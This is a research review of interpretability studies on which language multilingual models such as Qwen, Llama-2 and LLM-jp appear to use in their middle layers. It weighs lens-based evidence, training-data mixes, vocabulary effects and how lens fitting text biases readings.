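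A more serious problem with the Qwen3 result is that Qwen3 often wrote its responses in English, and a logit lens on the last layers will show English when the model is about to write an English word. On prompts entirely in one language, only 45.17% of Qwen3-32B's MMLU responses were in that language, averaged over six languages including English. If the model always answered English prompts in English, the figure for the other five would be about 34%. When the instructions were in English and only the question was in another language, the overall figure fell to 8.35%.

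Another experiment by Tamo and colleagues largely answers this objection, although they designed it for a different purpose. They fine-tuned only the last two layers of Qwen3-32B on exam questions in the five languages, with reasoning written in the language of the question. The share of MMLU responses in the right language rose from 8.35% to 99.62% on the mixed-language prompts. When they repeated the lens analysis, the prompt's language was much more probable in the late layers, but the early and middle layers had hardly changed.

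After the retraining, the model wrote its responses in languages such as Hindi, but the lens still gave mainly English readings in the middle layers. English output therefore can't be the whole explanation for those readings. The experiment also suggests that Qwen3 determines its output language very late, because retraining two layers was enough to change it.

Tamo and colleagues also compared the hidden states for translations of the same prompt, averaged over all tokens. Between layers 6 and 55, the cosine similarity with English was near 0.99 for Spanish and French, 0.95–0.97 for Arabic and Japanese, and just under 0.9 for Hindi. They take this as a sign of a shared semantic space. Their finding seems to conflict with Lim and colleagues' two-dimensional plots of 50 Belebele questions, which showed the languages further apart in the middle of Qwen2.5-32B than in the 3B model.

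Neither comparison is very strong evidence. Hidden states in a language model can share a large component whatever the text, so even unrelated prompts may have a high cosine similarity. We would need to know that baseline to interpret the 0.95. The plots, on the other hand, may exaggerate the separation between languages, because they keep only two of several thousand dimensions, and the directions with the most variation may be the ones that separate languages.

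### Where do Chinese words appear?

All of these measurements compare English with the language of the prompt. Two studies of Qwen3 looked at the top tokens without deciding in advance which languages to count, and both found Chinese tokens among them.

Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, compared three 8B models: the original Qwen3-8B; Swallow, a version trained further on Japanese text; and CAT-Thinking, which he made by rewarding Swallow for reasoning in Japanese. For each model, he looked at the lens's top five tokens at every layer for the first token of the written reasoning. He used 50 questions each from an English science test, its Japanese translation and a coding test, plus 30 from a mathematics competition.

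Because Chinese and Japanese share many characters, Jinnai classified tokens only as English or non-English. Qwen3-8B switched to English in an earlier layer than the two Japanese-trained models. But when he inspected the tokens by eye, he found many Chinese ones in Qwen3-8B and Swallow, while those in CAT-Thinking seemed to be mostly Japanese from the early layers on. His example is a science question in English. When the original Qwen3-8B reasoned about the questions in this English test, it typically began with a word such as "Okay" and never used hiragana, a script that Japanese text almost always contains, so the Chinese tokens came from neither the question nor the answer.

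This is the pattern that a Chinese pivot would produce, but the evidence for one is weak. The first token of the reasoning is a poor place to look for meaning because it mostly serves to open the text, before any discussion of the question. Chinese tokens such as 好的 ("okay") would be interesting, but Jinnai doesn't report how many of the tokens were translations. In the early layers, the Chinese tokens may also be noise. Qwen's vocabulary contains thousands of Chinese words, so the top five tokens of a nearly random ranking will often include some.

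Grouping Chinese with Japanese also hides any shift from one to the other. The curves for Swallow and CAT-Thinking are similar in the middle layers and clearly differ only in the last six, where CAT-Thinking's preference for non-English tokens is higher by 0.34 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. But training could have replaced Chinese words with Japanese ones in the middle layers without changing the combined count. The two languages can sometimes be separated, because hiragana and katakana occur only in Japanese, and some simplified characters, such as 这 (this), occur only in Chinese. Counting those tokens would give a lower bound for each language, although it would leave out the many words written the same way in both.

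Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, applied the lens to a difference between hidden states. They inserted mistakes such as "3 + 4 = 6" into a model's written reasoning about English mathematics problems. Sometimes the model repeated the mistake to the end of its reasoning but still gave the right final answer. Qwen3-4B did this in about 20% of cases on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Phan and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the final answers in these runs and subtracted the corresponding average for runs with correct reasoning. They interpret the result as a direction for spotting errors.

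They then multiplied this direction by the unembedding matrix. At layer 29 of Qwen3-4B, the ten highest tokens included "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually", along with 但却 (but yet) and 而且还 (and also). At layer 30, 而且还 ranked first. The top ten contained two Chinese words at each of layers 29 to 31, one at layer 32 and none at layer 33. In a Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the outputs of its R1 model, the Chinese words fit the meaning better and included 却 (but) and 但实际上 (but actually), alongside "Wait" and "however".

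The top-ranked tokens in Qwen3-4B have similar logits. At layer 29, the first has a logit of 1.78 and the tenth 1.56, which would make the first only about 1.25 times as probable as the tenth. "And also" has no obvious connection with errors, and the lists contain fragments such as "oque" and "choc". The direction does affect behaviour, since adding it to the hidden states raised the share of faulty solutions in which Qwen3-4B located the mistake from 52% to 56% on one benchmark. But we can't tell from this whether the direction's closeness to Chinese words contributes to the effect.

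Still, the subtraction makes this result useful in a way that ordinary lens readings are not. The model writes its answers in English in both sets of runs, so both averages should contain roughly the same general lean towards English. Call that lean $e$, and let $c_1$ and $c_0$ stand for everything else in the two averages:

$$(e + c_1) - (e + c_0) = c_1 - c_0$$

The lean towards English cancels, leaving what distinguishes the two sets of runs. In Qwen3-4B, this remainder is about as close to some Chinese words as to English ones. We would expect this if the model represented "something is wrong here" in a largely language-neutral form and had a separate lean towards English. The result is also compatible with Tamo and colleagues' finding that English leads at most layers, because they read whole hidden states, which include the lean.

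### How far do the studies conflict?

| Study | Model | Prompts | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen1.5, size not given | Not given | Not given | No English stage |
| Lim and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Up to 122 languages, averaged | Answer options in the prompt's language against English | English in the middle layers |
| Lim and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Same | Same | Prompt's language from layer 4 of 28 |
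| Lim and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | Same | Same | Prompt's language from layer 40 of 64 |
| Tamo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi, Japanese | Language of the top word at every position | English in most layers |
| Tamo and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Same | Same | English until about layer 55 of 64 |
| Jinnai | Qwen3-8B | English, Japanese | English against non-English in the top five tokens | Shift from non-English to English; many Chinese tokens |
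| Phan and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | English | Top ten tokens for an error-spotting direction | English and Chinese together at layers 29–32 |

The results differ most between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Qwen2.5-7B favoured the prompt's language from layer 4, while the slightly larger Qwen3-8B favoured English in most layers. The two 32B models switched languages about 15 layers apart, even though they have the same number of layers. Size therefore doesn't explain the difference between generations, but it may matter within each one. In both, the largest model tested returned to the prompt's language more fully than the smallest, although the order of the 7B and 32B models in Qwen2.5 doesn't fit a simple trend.

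Differences in the questions and languages don't explain it well either. Both studies used translations of the MMLU exam and included Spanish, Hindi and Japanese. Lim and colleagues also averaged over many languages with little training text, especially on Belebele, and this may have raised their ratios. But they report the same general pattern on all three sets of questions.

The conflict can arise solely from which words each study counts. Suppose that at some layer, after a Chinese prompt, the lens gives 20% to "the", 0.2% to 花 and 0.1% to "flower". Tamo and colleagues' method would record English, because "the" is the top token. Lim and colleagues' method would record Chinese, because 花 is twice as probable as "flower" and "the" isn't one of the answers. Both descriptions of the layer would be correct. The first better reflects the hidden state's general lean toward a language, and the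 second better reflects the language in which the state represents this particular answer, though copying from the prompt may distort the second result.

The same problem arises with two studies of Qwen3-8B. Tamo and colleagues found English in most layers, while Jinnai found many Chinese tokens. Tamo and colleagues looked at every position but counted only the top token at each. Jinnai looked at one position and counted the top five tokens, so his results would include a second-ranked Chinese token that theirs would miss.

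None of these studies applied the same measure to both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, so we can't rule out a real change between the generations. The English readings for Qwen3 seem the most reliable, because they held when the output language changed. They also fit the English default that Qian and Scherrer found in Qwen3.5-9B by patching, rather than by reading words from a hidden state.

These studies provide little evidence about Chinese prompts. Lim and colleagues included Chinese but averaged it with the other languages, and the Qwen3 lens studies didn't use it. The larger measurements also didn't directly test whether Qwen uses Chinese as a pivot. For a Hindi question, Lim and colleagues' ratio includes only Hindi and English, so it would leave out any Chinese word that Qwen2.5 favoured. English dominates Tamo and colleagues' Qwen3 results, so the top word could rarely have been Chinese, at least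 for the five languages they tested.

Repeating the lens analysis on Chinese prompts would fill part of this gap, but the result can also depend on the lens. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) reports that, in Qwen3.5-9B, Jacobian lenses fitted on English text and those fitted on Chinese text rank different tokens first for 51–80% of prompts.

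## Does the mix of training languages decide the latent language?

Outsiders can only estimate how much of Qwen's training text was Chinese, so studying Qwen alone isn't enough to tell whether the latent language follows the training text. Researchers have therefore compared models trained on different mixes of languages. Some developers trained their models on two or more languages from the start, and others took an English-dominant model and trained it further on another language. These models mostly show less English in their middle layers than Llama-2. But they also differ from Llama-2 in when the other language was introduced in training and in how their vocabularies split its words, and either difference could also reduce the English in those layers.

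### The semantic hub hypothesis

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed that a language model maps different kinds of input into one shared space, where inputs with similar meanings lie close together. The inputs can be sentences in different languages, sums, program code, images or sounds. The name comes from a theory in neuroscience, in which a central hub in the brain combines information from more specialised regions. The hypothesis also holds that if one language dominates the training text, its words should lie nearest to the states in the shared space, so the logit lens should show that language whatever the input.

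To test for a shared space, Wu and colleagues ran 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences through four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two were the English-dominant Llama-2 and Llama-3. The others were Baichuan-2, which they class as Chinese-dominant, and BLOOM, which has no dominant language. They checked whether the state for a Chinese sentence was closer to the state for its translation than to the state for an unrelated English sentence:

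$$\cos(h_{\text{zh}},\, h_{\text{translation}}) > \cos(h_{\text{zh}},\, h_{\text{unrelated}})$$

The similarity figures for Qwen3 had no baseline, but here the unrelated sentences provide one. Translations were more similar to each other than unrelated sentences were, most clearly in the middle layers. This was also true for BLOOM.

To find out which language the space lies nearest to, they scored every token in the vocabulary by how typical it is of each language, then weighted those scores by the lens's probabilities:

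$$P_j(\text{language } \ell) \propto \sum_t P(\ell \mid t)\, P_j(t)$$

These results are averages over 10,000 Wikipedia sentences in English and Chinese. When the Llama models were given Chinese text, their middle layers were closer to English, and only the last few layers were closer to Chinese. When Baichuan-2 was given English text, its middle layers were closer to Chinese, although neither the text nor its expected continuation contained any Chinese. BLOOM's middle layers were not clearly closest to any language, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning. BLOOM therefore seems to have a shared space that the lens can't decode into any language.

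Wu and colleagues also tested whether models use the shared space. Steering Llama-3's continuations of Chinese product reviews with the difference between its states for "Good" and "Bad" worked about as well as using the difference between 好 (good) and 坏 (bad). They also tested arithmetic. Given "4=1+", a model would normally write 3. The researchers added the difference between its states for "two" and "three", taken from sums written out in English words. At the most effective strength, the model wrote 2 and then added "+1" in more than 90% of cases, which kept the sum correct. The intervention had changed a quantity that later steps relied on, as well as the next word.

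However, they ran these language and arithmetic interventions only on Llama models. For Baichuan-2, the evidence shows only that the states lie near Chinese words, not that Chinese words would steer them better than English ones.

The hypothesis leaves open what happens when two languages are both dominant. The larger one might supply the nearest words for every task, each might supply them for different tasks, or neither might be readable, as in BLOOM. Baichuan-2 looks like an example of the first possibility, but only if Chinese dominates its training text. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, class the 13B version as balanced between English and Chinese, and note that its makers haven't disclosed the proportions.

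### Llama-2, Swallow and LLM-jp

The clearest comparison of training mixes uses Japanese, for which developers have published the figures. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compares Llama-2 with Swallow, a version of Llama-2 trained further on mostly Japanese text, and LLM-jp-v2.0, trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese. All three models have 13 billion parameters and 40 layers, so this Swallow is not the 8B model of the same name in Jinnai's study.

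The researchers used 166 words in English, French, Japanese and Chinese. As in the Llama-2 experiments, the models had to translate a word, repeat it or fill it into a description. Many of the words take several tokens, so the researchers multiplied the lens's probabilities for the successive tokens:

$$P_j(w) = \prod_k P_j(x_k \mid x_1, \dots, x_{k-1})$$

| | Llama-2 | Swallow | LLM-jp-v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
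| Training text | 2,000 billion tokens: 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | Llama-2's, then 100 billion more: 10% English, 90% Japanese | 300 billion tokens: 50% English, 50% Japanese |
| Vocabulary | 32,000 tokens | 43,176 | 96,867 |
| Middle layers, working in Japanese | English | English and Japanese | Mainly Japanese |
| Working in Chinese | English | Both, with English ahead | Japanese well ahead of English |
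| Working in French | English | Both, with English ahead | English ahead of Japanese |

LLM-jp is the most interesting of the three for Chinese–English models because it has two dominant languages, Japanese and English, and neither leads in every task. When it repeats Japanese words or fills them in, the lens shows almost no English. When it works in Chinese or French, which are rare in its training text, the lens shows more of whichever dominant language is closer to the target. Zhong and colleagues concluded that a model with two latent languages uses the one more closely related to the language it is producing.

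Swallow was an exception that they could not explain. Japanese was more probable when Swallow translated from Chinese to French than from French to Chinese. They suggested that French–Chinese word pairs in its training text might be responsible, but had no way to check.

In the 2025 paper, Zhong and colleagues extended the comparison to Chinese, French and Arabic, testing one further-trained model and one trained from scratch for each language. When filling in words in their specialised language, the models trained from scratch mostly showed that language from the early layers on, while most of the further-trained models still relied mainly on English. Jais, the Arabic model trained from scratch, was trained on twice as much English (59.0%) as Arabic (29.4%), so a language apparently doesn't need to make up most of the training data to be the main latent language for tasks in that language.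 The Arabic result is less certain than the Japanese one because GPT-4 produced the Arabic words and the researchers could not check them all by hand.

They also found that the source language mattered in translation. In LLM-jp-3 and Baichuan-2, a latent language close to the source appeared first, then one close to the target, and finally the target itself. If Baichuan-2 follows this pattern consistently, English should appear first when it translates from French to Japanese, then Chinese, then Japanese.

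This seems to contradict the finding of Wu and colleagues that Baichuan-2 is closer to Chinese even when it reads English. If the model uses the nearest language, English text should produce English throughout. The two groups tested different sizes of the model and also measured different things. Wu and colleagues summed over the whole vocabulary, which measures a general lean toward one language, while Zhong and colleagues followed the translations of one particular answer. As with the conflicting results for Qwen, both findings could be true of the same hidden states.

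### Is the nearest language really a language?

"Nearest" could mean historically related, similar in meaning or similar in spelling, and the word list makes these hard to separate. Zhong and colleagues excluded Chinese and Japanese words with identical forms, but many of the remaining pairs still share a character. Chinese 原则 and Japanese 原則 (principle) both begin with 原, and 音乐 and 音楽 (music) both begin with 音. If a model is about to write 原则 and the lens gives a high probability to 原, that probability also counts toward the Japanese word. French "principe" and English "principle" pose the same problem.

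Spelling can't be the whole explanation. When translating French "préparation" to Chinese 准备, for example, LLM-jp-3 had the Japanese word 準備 as its top token at intermediate layers, which shares no character with the Chinese word. Llama-2 showed the English fragment "prepar" instead, and Swallow showed both.

Even this example could also be explained by the model's vocabulary. The Chinese answer begins with a single byte of the character 准, which suggests that the vocabulary has no token for that character. A lens can only show words that have a row in the unembedding matrix. If LLM-jp has a row for 準備 but none for 准备, a state that represented preparation in a neutral form, or even specifically in Chinese, could still look Japanese. Comparing English with Chinese would avoid most of the spelling problem, because the two languages use different scripts, but the vocabulary problem would remain.

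### Aya-23, Llama 3.1 and Chinese-LLaMA-2

In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues compared Aya-23-8B, which was trained on many languages, with Llama 3.1-8B, which was trained mostly on English, and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a Llama-2 model adapted to Chinese. Aya-23-8B covers 23 languages, and they describe its training mix as balanced, although the mix isn't public. About 8% of Llama 3.1-8B's training tokens are multilingual. Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B has more than 20,000 tokens added to its vocabulary and was trained further on large amounts of Chinese.

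The models translated single words after five solved examples, in 54 combinations of languages. The researchers added up the lens's probabilities for the answer and its synonyms in each of 13 languages. Their plots for English-to-Chinese translation look quite different from each other:

- In Llama 3.1, English led until Chinese appeared in the final layers.
- In Aya-23, English also led, but several other languages appeared between layers 20 and 27 of 32, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target.
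- In Chinese-LLaMA-2, Chinese led through most layers.

Across all the translation tasks, Aya-23 and Llama 3.1 differed significantly in how strongly 8 of the 13 languages appeared. The output language mattered more than the input language, changing the readings for 12 of the 13 languages compared with 7. This fits the Japanese experiments, where the output language also had a large effect.

Spelling overlap could again explain the Japanese words in Aya-23, and Trinley and colleagues acknowledge that some overlap probably remains in their word list. The Chinese-LLaMA-2 plot can't establish a Chinese pivot, because the answers were also in Chinese.

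Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, avoided part of this problem by leaving English out of both sides of the translation. They had Llama-2-7B, Aya-23-8B and Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model, translate words among nine other languages, including Chinese, and tracked English as a possible latent language. The English signal was strongest in Llama-2-7B and weakest in Apertus-8B, where the target language's signal also rose earlier. They ranked the models by accuracy on multilingual exam questions because the full training mixes were not available. The result links a weaker English signal to multilingual ability, which depends on more than the proportions of the training text.

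### Share, order and vocabulary

The amount of Japanese each model saw doesn't explain the differences between Llama-2, Swallow and LLM-jp very well. Swallow's further training was 90% Japanese, but it came on top of Llama-2's two trillion tokens. In total, Swallow saw about 92 billion tokens of Japanese and 1,804 billion of English, so its overall share of Japanese was only about 4.4%. Takase and Honda estimate Qwen's share of Chinese at 16–23%. If share alone decided the latent language, and 4.4% is enough for Japanese to appear in Swallow, we would expect Chinese to be easy to find in Qwen.

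However, Swallow was trained on nearly all its Japanese text at the end, which may have given Japanese more influence than its share suggests, because a network's weights keep changing during training and the most recent text can have a disproportionate effect. But the influence of the earlier English text seems hard to remove. Even after 100 billion tokens that were nine-tenths Japanese, Swallow's middle layers still showed more English than Japanese when it worked in Chinese or French. *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on building a Southeast Asian model, used a Chinese word-filling task to track two 7B models through training. In both, English remained strong around layer 24 across the checkpoints, while deeper layers moved increasingly towards Chinese. In the model trained only on parallel texts, Chinese overtook English only in the later stages of training.

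Instruction tuning, in which developers teach a finished model to follow requests, is another test of whether training order matters, because its data is often less multilingual than the original training text. Bayazit and colleagues expected it to push models towards English, but they found little systematic shift when they compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning usually involves far less text than Swallow's further training, though, so this result is weak evidence about what happens when a developer adds 100 billion tokens in a new language.

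The third difference is the vocabulary. LLM-jp has three times as many tokens as Llama-2, and Swallow has 11,176 more than Llama-2. A whole-word token could change the computation, since the model no longer has to assemble the word from pieces in its early layers. It could also change only the measurement. Suppose a Japanese word is a single token in LLM-jp and the lens gives it a probability of 0.5. If Llama-2 splits the word into three tokens and the lens gives each one 0.5, the word's probability is only 0.125. Part of the rise in Japanese from Llama-2 to LLM-jp could come from multiplying fewer probabilities. English words are less affected, because all three vocabularies probably contain common English words as single tokens.

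Vocabulary can't fully explain the latent language either, because even single-token Chinese words appeared in later layers than English ones in Llama-2 when the task depended on meaning. But having single tokens for whole Chinese words might matter more in a model trained on a lot of Chinese.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, separated the effect of English's share of the training data from the other two causes by training their own small models. They trained the models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, lowering the English share in steps from 90% to 20% and dividing the rest equally among the other four. All the models used a vocabulary built from equal amounts of the five languages. The larger models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. The researchers also trained a model on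 25% each of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English.

They then trained a cross-layer transcoder for each model, a second network that rewrites part of the model's computation as a sum of features, each active on only some texts. For every feature $f$, they measured how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages:

$$H(f) = -\sum_{\ell} p_\ell(f) \log p_\ell(f)$$

where $p_\ell(f)$ is the share of the sequences activating $f$ that are in language $\ell$. A feature that responds only to Chinese scores 0, and one that responds equally to all five languages gets the maximum.

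In every 12-layer model, the average was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. The model trained without English had the same curve, with its peak in layers 5 and 6. A shared space therefore doesn't require English, or any dominant language. However, as the English share of the mix rose, the overlap between English features and those of other languages increased from 77% to 84%.

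This is the best evidence that the two parts of the semantic hub hypothesis depend on different things. Models seem to develop a shared space with any of these mixes, while the mix affects which language that space lies nearer to. But Harrasse and colleagues measured shared features, not which language's words rank higher in the lens's output, so the claim about the mix's effect still relies mainly on the less controlled comparisons. Their models were also far smaller than Qwen. The rise and fall didn't appear in their 4-layer models, so depth matters at least in small models.

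### What to expect from Qwen and DeepSeek

Qwen resembles LLM-jp in that its developers trained it on both languages from the start and its vocabulary contains many whole Chinese words. But its training data has an estimated three to five times as much English as Chinese, which places it between Jais, at two to one, and Llama-2. Based on LLM-jp and Jais, we would predict that Qwen's main latent language is Chinese when it works in Chinese and English when it works in French. Based only on each language's share of the training data, we would predict English in both cases.

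Japanese prompts can test whether the nearest-language rule carries over to Qwen3, because Chinese is much closer to Japanese than English is, at least in writing. If the rule held, Chinese should lead, but Tamo and colleagues found English ahead in most layers. Although their count of top tokens could have missed a lead for Chinese among the possible answers, the rule doesn't clearly hold for Qwen3. English may outweigh Chinese too heavily in Qwen3's training, or the rule may apply only to short word tasks like the ones Zhong and colleagues used.

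The prediction is even less certain for DeepSeek-V3, because its undisclosed ratio of English to Chinese training data could be anywhere from balanced, as in LLM-jp, to heavily English. Baichuan-2 is more similar to both families than the Japanese models are, but its proportions are also undisclosed, so we can't tell from it how much Chinese data is needed for Chinese to become a latent language.

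### A controlled Chinese–English comparison

A proper test would compare models that differ in only one respect. To test the share of Chinese, researchers could train models of the same size on 10%, 50% and 90% Chinese, with the rest in English, using one vocabulary and mixing the two languages throughout. To test order, they could train two more versions of the 50% model on the same documents, one with all the English first and the other with all the Chinese first. To test vocabulary, they could train another version of the 50% model on the same text, using a vocabulary that has single Chinese characters but no longer Chinese words. This would require six models, or more if researchers repeated the runs to check for chance differences.

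When the total amount of training text is fixed, adding Chinese also removes English, so either change could weaken the English signal. *Double Trouble* (2026) addresses this by comparing small English-only models with bilingual ones, with Chinese as one of eight second languages. In one comparison, both models get 1,500 training steps of English, and the bilingual one gets another 1,500 in the second language. In another, both get 3,000 steps in total. The strictest version also trains the two models on different English documents, so that shared text can't explain any similarity between them.

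The prompts should include English-to-English and Chinese-to-Chinese tasks, with test words that are single tokens in both languages wherever possible. Building the vocabulary from equal amounts of text in each language doesn't guarantee this. In the models that Harrasse and colleagues trained, the tokenizer still often split Arabic words into small fragments, which the first layers had to put back together.

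## How far can a lens reading be trusted as evidence of language?

Most of the evidence so far about Qwen's latent language consists of words that a lens ranked highly in the middle layers. Those words depend on the hidden state, but also on how the lens transforms it and on which words have a row in the unembedding matrix. A lens that favours English could return English words even for a state that isn't specific to any language.

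The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing in a middle layer as in the last one. This assumption holds well near the output and poorly in earlier layers, which is one reason early layers yield unrelated fragments. Fitted lenses try to correct for this by converting the hidden state into the form it would have at the last layer. Researchers estimate the conversion from a sample of text, so their choice of text can affect the reading.

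### The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

The tuned lens has a separate matrix $A_j$ and vector $b_j$ for each layer $j$:

$$P_j = \text{softmax}\big(U(A_j h^{(j)} + b_j)\big)$$

Training adjusts the tuned lens's $A_j$ and $b_j$ until $P_j$ matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible across the sample, which is why Wendler and colleagues avoided this lens. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the answer when a model works something out without writing down the steps.

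Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, is based on what happens when a hidden state changes slightly. Suppose we nudge the state at position $i$ of layer $j$. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final hidden state at that position and at every later one. The Jacobian is the matrix that gives the resulting shift for any small nudge. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text:

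$$J_j = \mathbb{E}_{i,\;k \ge i,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_k^{(m)}}{\partial h_i^{(j)}}\right], \qquad P_j = \text{softmax}\big(U\,\text{norm}(J_j h_i^{(j)})\big)$$

Here $m$ is the last layer and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling. Replacing $J_j$ with the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged, gives the logit lens. The top tokens are those the state would make the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average over many contexts.

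In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens gave "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Neither number was in the text Claude was writing.

The directions the lens finds also affect what the model does. In one test, Claude silently chose a sport. When the researchers swapped the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction, Claude reported rugby. Across 14 categories, such swaps brought the new word into the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials.

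Most of a concept's representation is outside the part that the lens can read. Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors for various concepts into a combination of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens directions accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping them changed the model's output word as intended in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. So the readable part largely determines which word the model outputs, but these results don't show what form the rest of the model's processing takes.

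### English words from a Chinese prompt

Gurnee and colleagues built the lens to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Anthropic's companion post, *A global workspace in language models* (6 July 2026), compares these concepts with thoughts that people can describe and control. The lens produces words in a particular language, but the model may not be working in that language. According to *Sparse Readout Prism*, Gurnee and colleagues obtained English tokens from the intermediate states for a Chinese prompt and took them as evidence that the computation was in English. Schut and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with the logit lens.

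The English words could also come from the text used to fit the lens. If that text is mostly English, the average Jacobian mainly captures how later layers turn hidden states into English words, and the lens would apply the same conversion to a hidden state from a Chinese prompt.

Matteo He and colleagues at the University of Cambridge tested this in *Sparse Readout Prism* by changing only the text used to fit the lens. For both Qwen3.5-9B and Mistral's Ministral-3-8B, they fitted one Jacobian lens on 100 English web texts and another on 100 Chinese ones, then used both to read the same hidden states at the last position of 80 prompts. They also tried ridge lenses, which use a form of linear regression and are related to the tuned lens.

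The table gives the share of prompts for which two lenses had different top tokens. The four columns are layers 21, 24, 26 and 29 in Qwen and layers 22, 26, 28 and 31 in Ministral.

| Model and lenses compared | Texts per lens | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: English and Chinese Jacobian | 100 | 80% | 66% | 51% | 62% |
| Qwen: English and Chinese Jacobian | 300 | 79% | 61% | 54% | 64% |
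| Qwen: English and German Jacobian | 100 | 80% | 78% | 50% | 29% |
| Qwen: English and Chinese ridge | 100 | 91% | 94% | 78% | 24% |
| Qwen: English Jacobian and English ridge | 100 | 92% | 62% | 49% | 49% |
| Ministral: English and Chinese Jacobian | 100 | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| Ministral: two English Jacobian | 100 | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Ministral: two Chinese Jacobian | 100 | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

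Different top tokens can be in the same language, so He and colleagues also counted scripts. For each Qwen prompt, they found the most common script among each lens's top tokens across the layers. On 39 of the 80 prompts, it was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. A researcher using only one of the lenses could have concluded that Qwen was working in that lens's language on these prompts.

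### London and 伦敦

One of the Chinese prompts contains a statement that the capital of China is Beijing, followed by a request for the capital of the UK. The English lens gives "London" and the Chinese lens gives 伦敦 (London) for the same hidden state at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B.

To see what the two readings have in common, He and colleagues broke the rows of the unembedding matrix into shared parts. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each row as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. (Researchers more often train these networks on hidden states.) For token $t$,

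$$u_t = \mu + \sum_i z_{t,i}\, d_i + r_t$$

where $\mu$ is the average row, $d_i$ is a direction called a feature, $z_{t,i}$ is how much of it the token uses, and $r_t$ is what the sum leaves out. If $\tilde{h}$ is the state after the lens has transformed it, feature $i$ contributes $z_{t,i}\,(d_i \cdot \tilde{h})$ to the token's score. The contributions for "London" and 伦敦 can then be compared directly, although the words are in different scripts.

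The same feature makes the largest contribution to both words. The two lenses therefore give similar readings of a large part of what the state contains, but differ in which language's word fits it best.

When the English and Chinese lenses had different top tokens, the largest feature was still the same in 44% of cases for Qwen and 60–61% for Ministral. In Qwen, the match also depended on the layer. Across all prompts, the largest feature was the same for 70–75% at the three later layers but only 26% at layer 21, so the lenses at layer 21 often seem to differ in content as well as language.

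He and colleagues also compared the full lists of feature contributions. The lists from the English and Chinese lenses had an average cosine similarity of about 0.70 in both models. The similarity was below 0.10 between different concepts from the same kind of task, so the overlap isn't just due to similar prompts. But two Ministral lenses fitted on the same language had a similarity of 0.98–0.99, so the language of the fitting text affects more than which of two translations appears.

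The shared feature is in the unembedding matrix, where the rows for "London" and 伦敦 have a direction in common, so it doesn't show that Qwen's hidden state is language-neutral. A state that represented specifically the English word would also align with that direction and somewhat raise the score of 伦敦. The experiment shows that the lens can't distinguish a language-neutral state from an English one.

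### Why the fitting text changes the reading

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, explain mathematically what the average Jacobian measures. Let $f$ be the function by which the remaining layers turn a hidden state $h$ into the final states. If the hidden states in the fitting text follow a normal distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

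The right-hand side is the slope of the least-squares straight-line fit to $f$, so it depends on the data. Real hidden states are not exactly normal, so the equation holds only approximately for them.

The same state can give different readings depending on the text used to fit the lens. Suppose the later layers square a number, so $f(h) = h^2$ and the slope at any point is $2h$. If the states average 1 in the English fitting text and 3 in the Chinese text, the average slopes are 2 and 6. Each lens multiplies a state by its average slope, so a state of 2 gives a reading of 4 with the English lens and 12 with the Chinese one. If $f$ were a straight line, both lenses would have the same slope whatever text they were fitted on.

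Something similar probably happens in a real model. Later layers turn a concept into an English word when the surrounding text is English and into a Chinese word when it is Chinese. A lens fitted by averaging over texts in one language would include the conversion into that language, so it would turn the concept into a word in that language too.

Yan and colleagues found that the errors of the straight-line approximation in Qwen3-8B are smaller in layers closer to the output. This partly matches the results for Qwen3.5-9B, where the English and Chinese Jacobian lenses disagreed most at the earliest layer tested. But their disagreement rose again from 51% to 62% between layers 26 and 29, while the disagreement between the English and German lenses fell from 50% to 29%.

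Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs dominates the average. In later layers, many of these pairs connect a position with itself, so the lens mostly reflects the next token. A Chinese word that the lens shows near the end of a Chinese answer may therefore be only the word the model is about to write.

### How much of the evidence does this affect?

The fitting-text problem doesn't affect the plain logit lens, which isn't fitted to a text sample. The English stage in Llama-2 and the English readings in Qwen3 therefore can't be a side effect of English fitting text. The problem does make English words from a Jacobian lens weaker evidence that a model processes a Chinese prompt through English.

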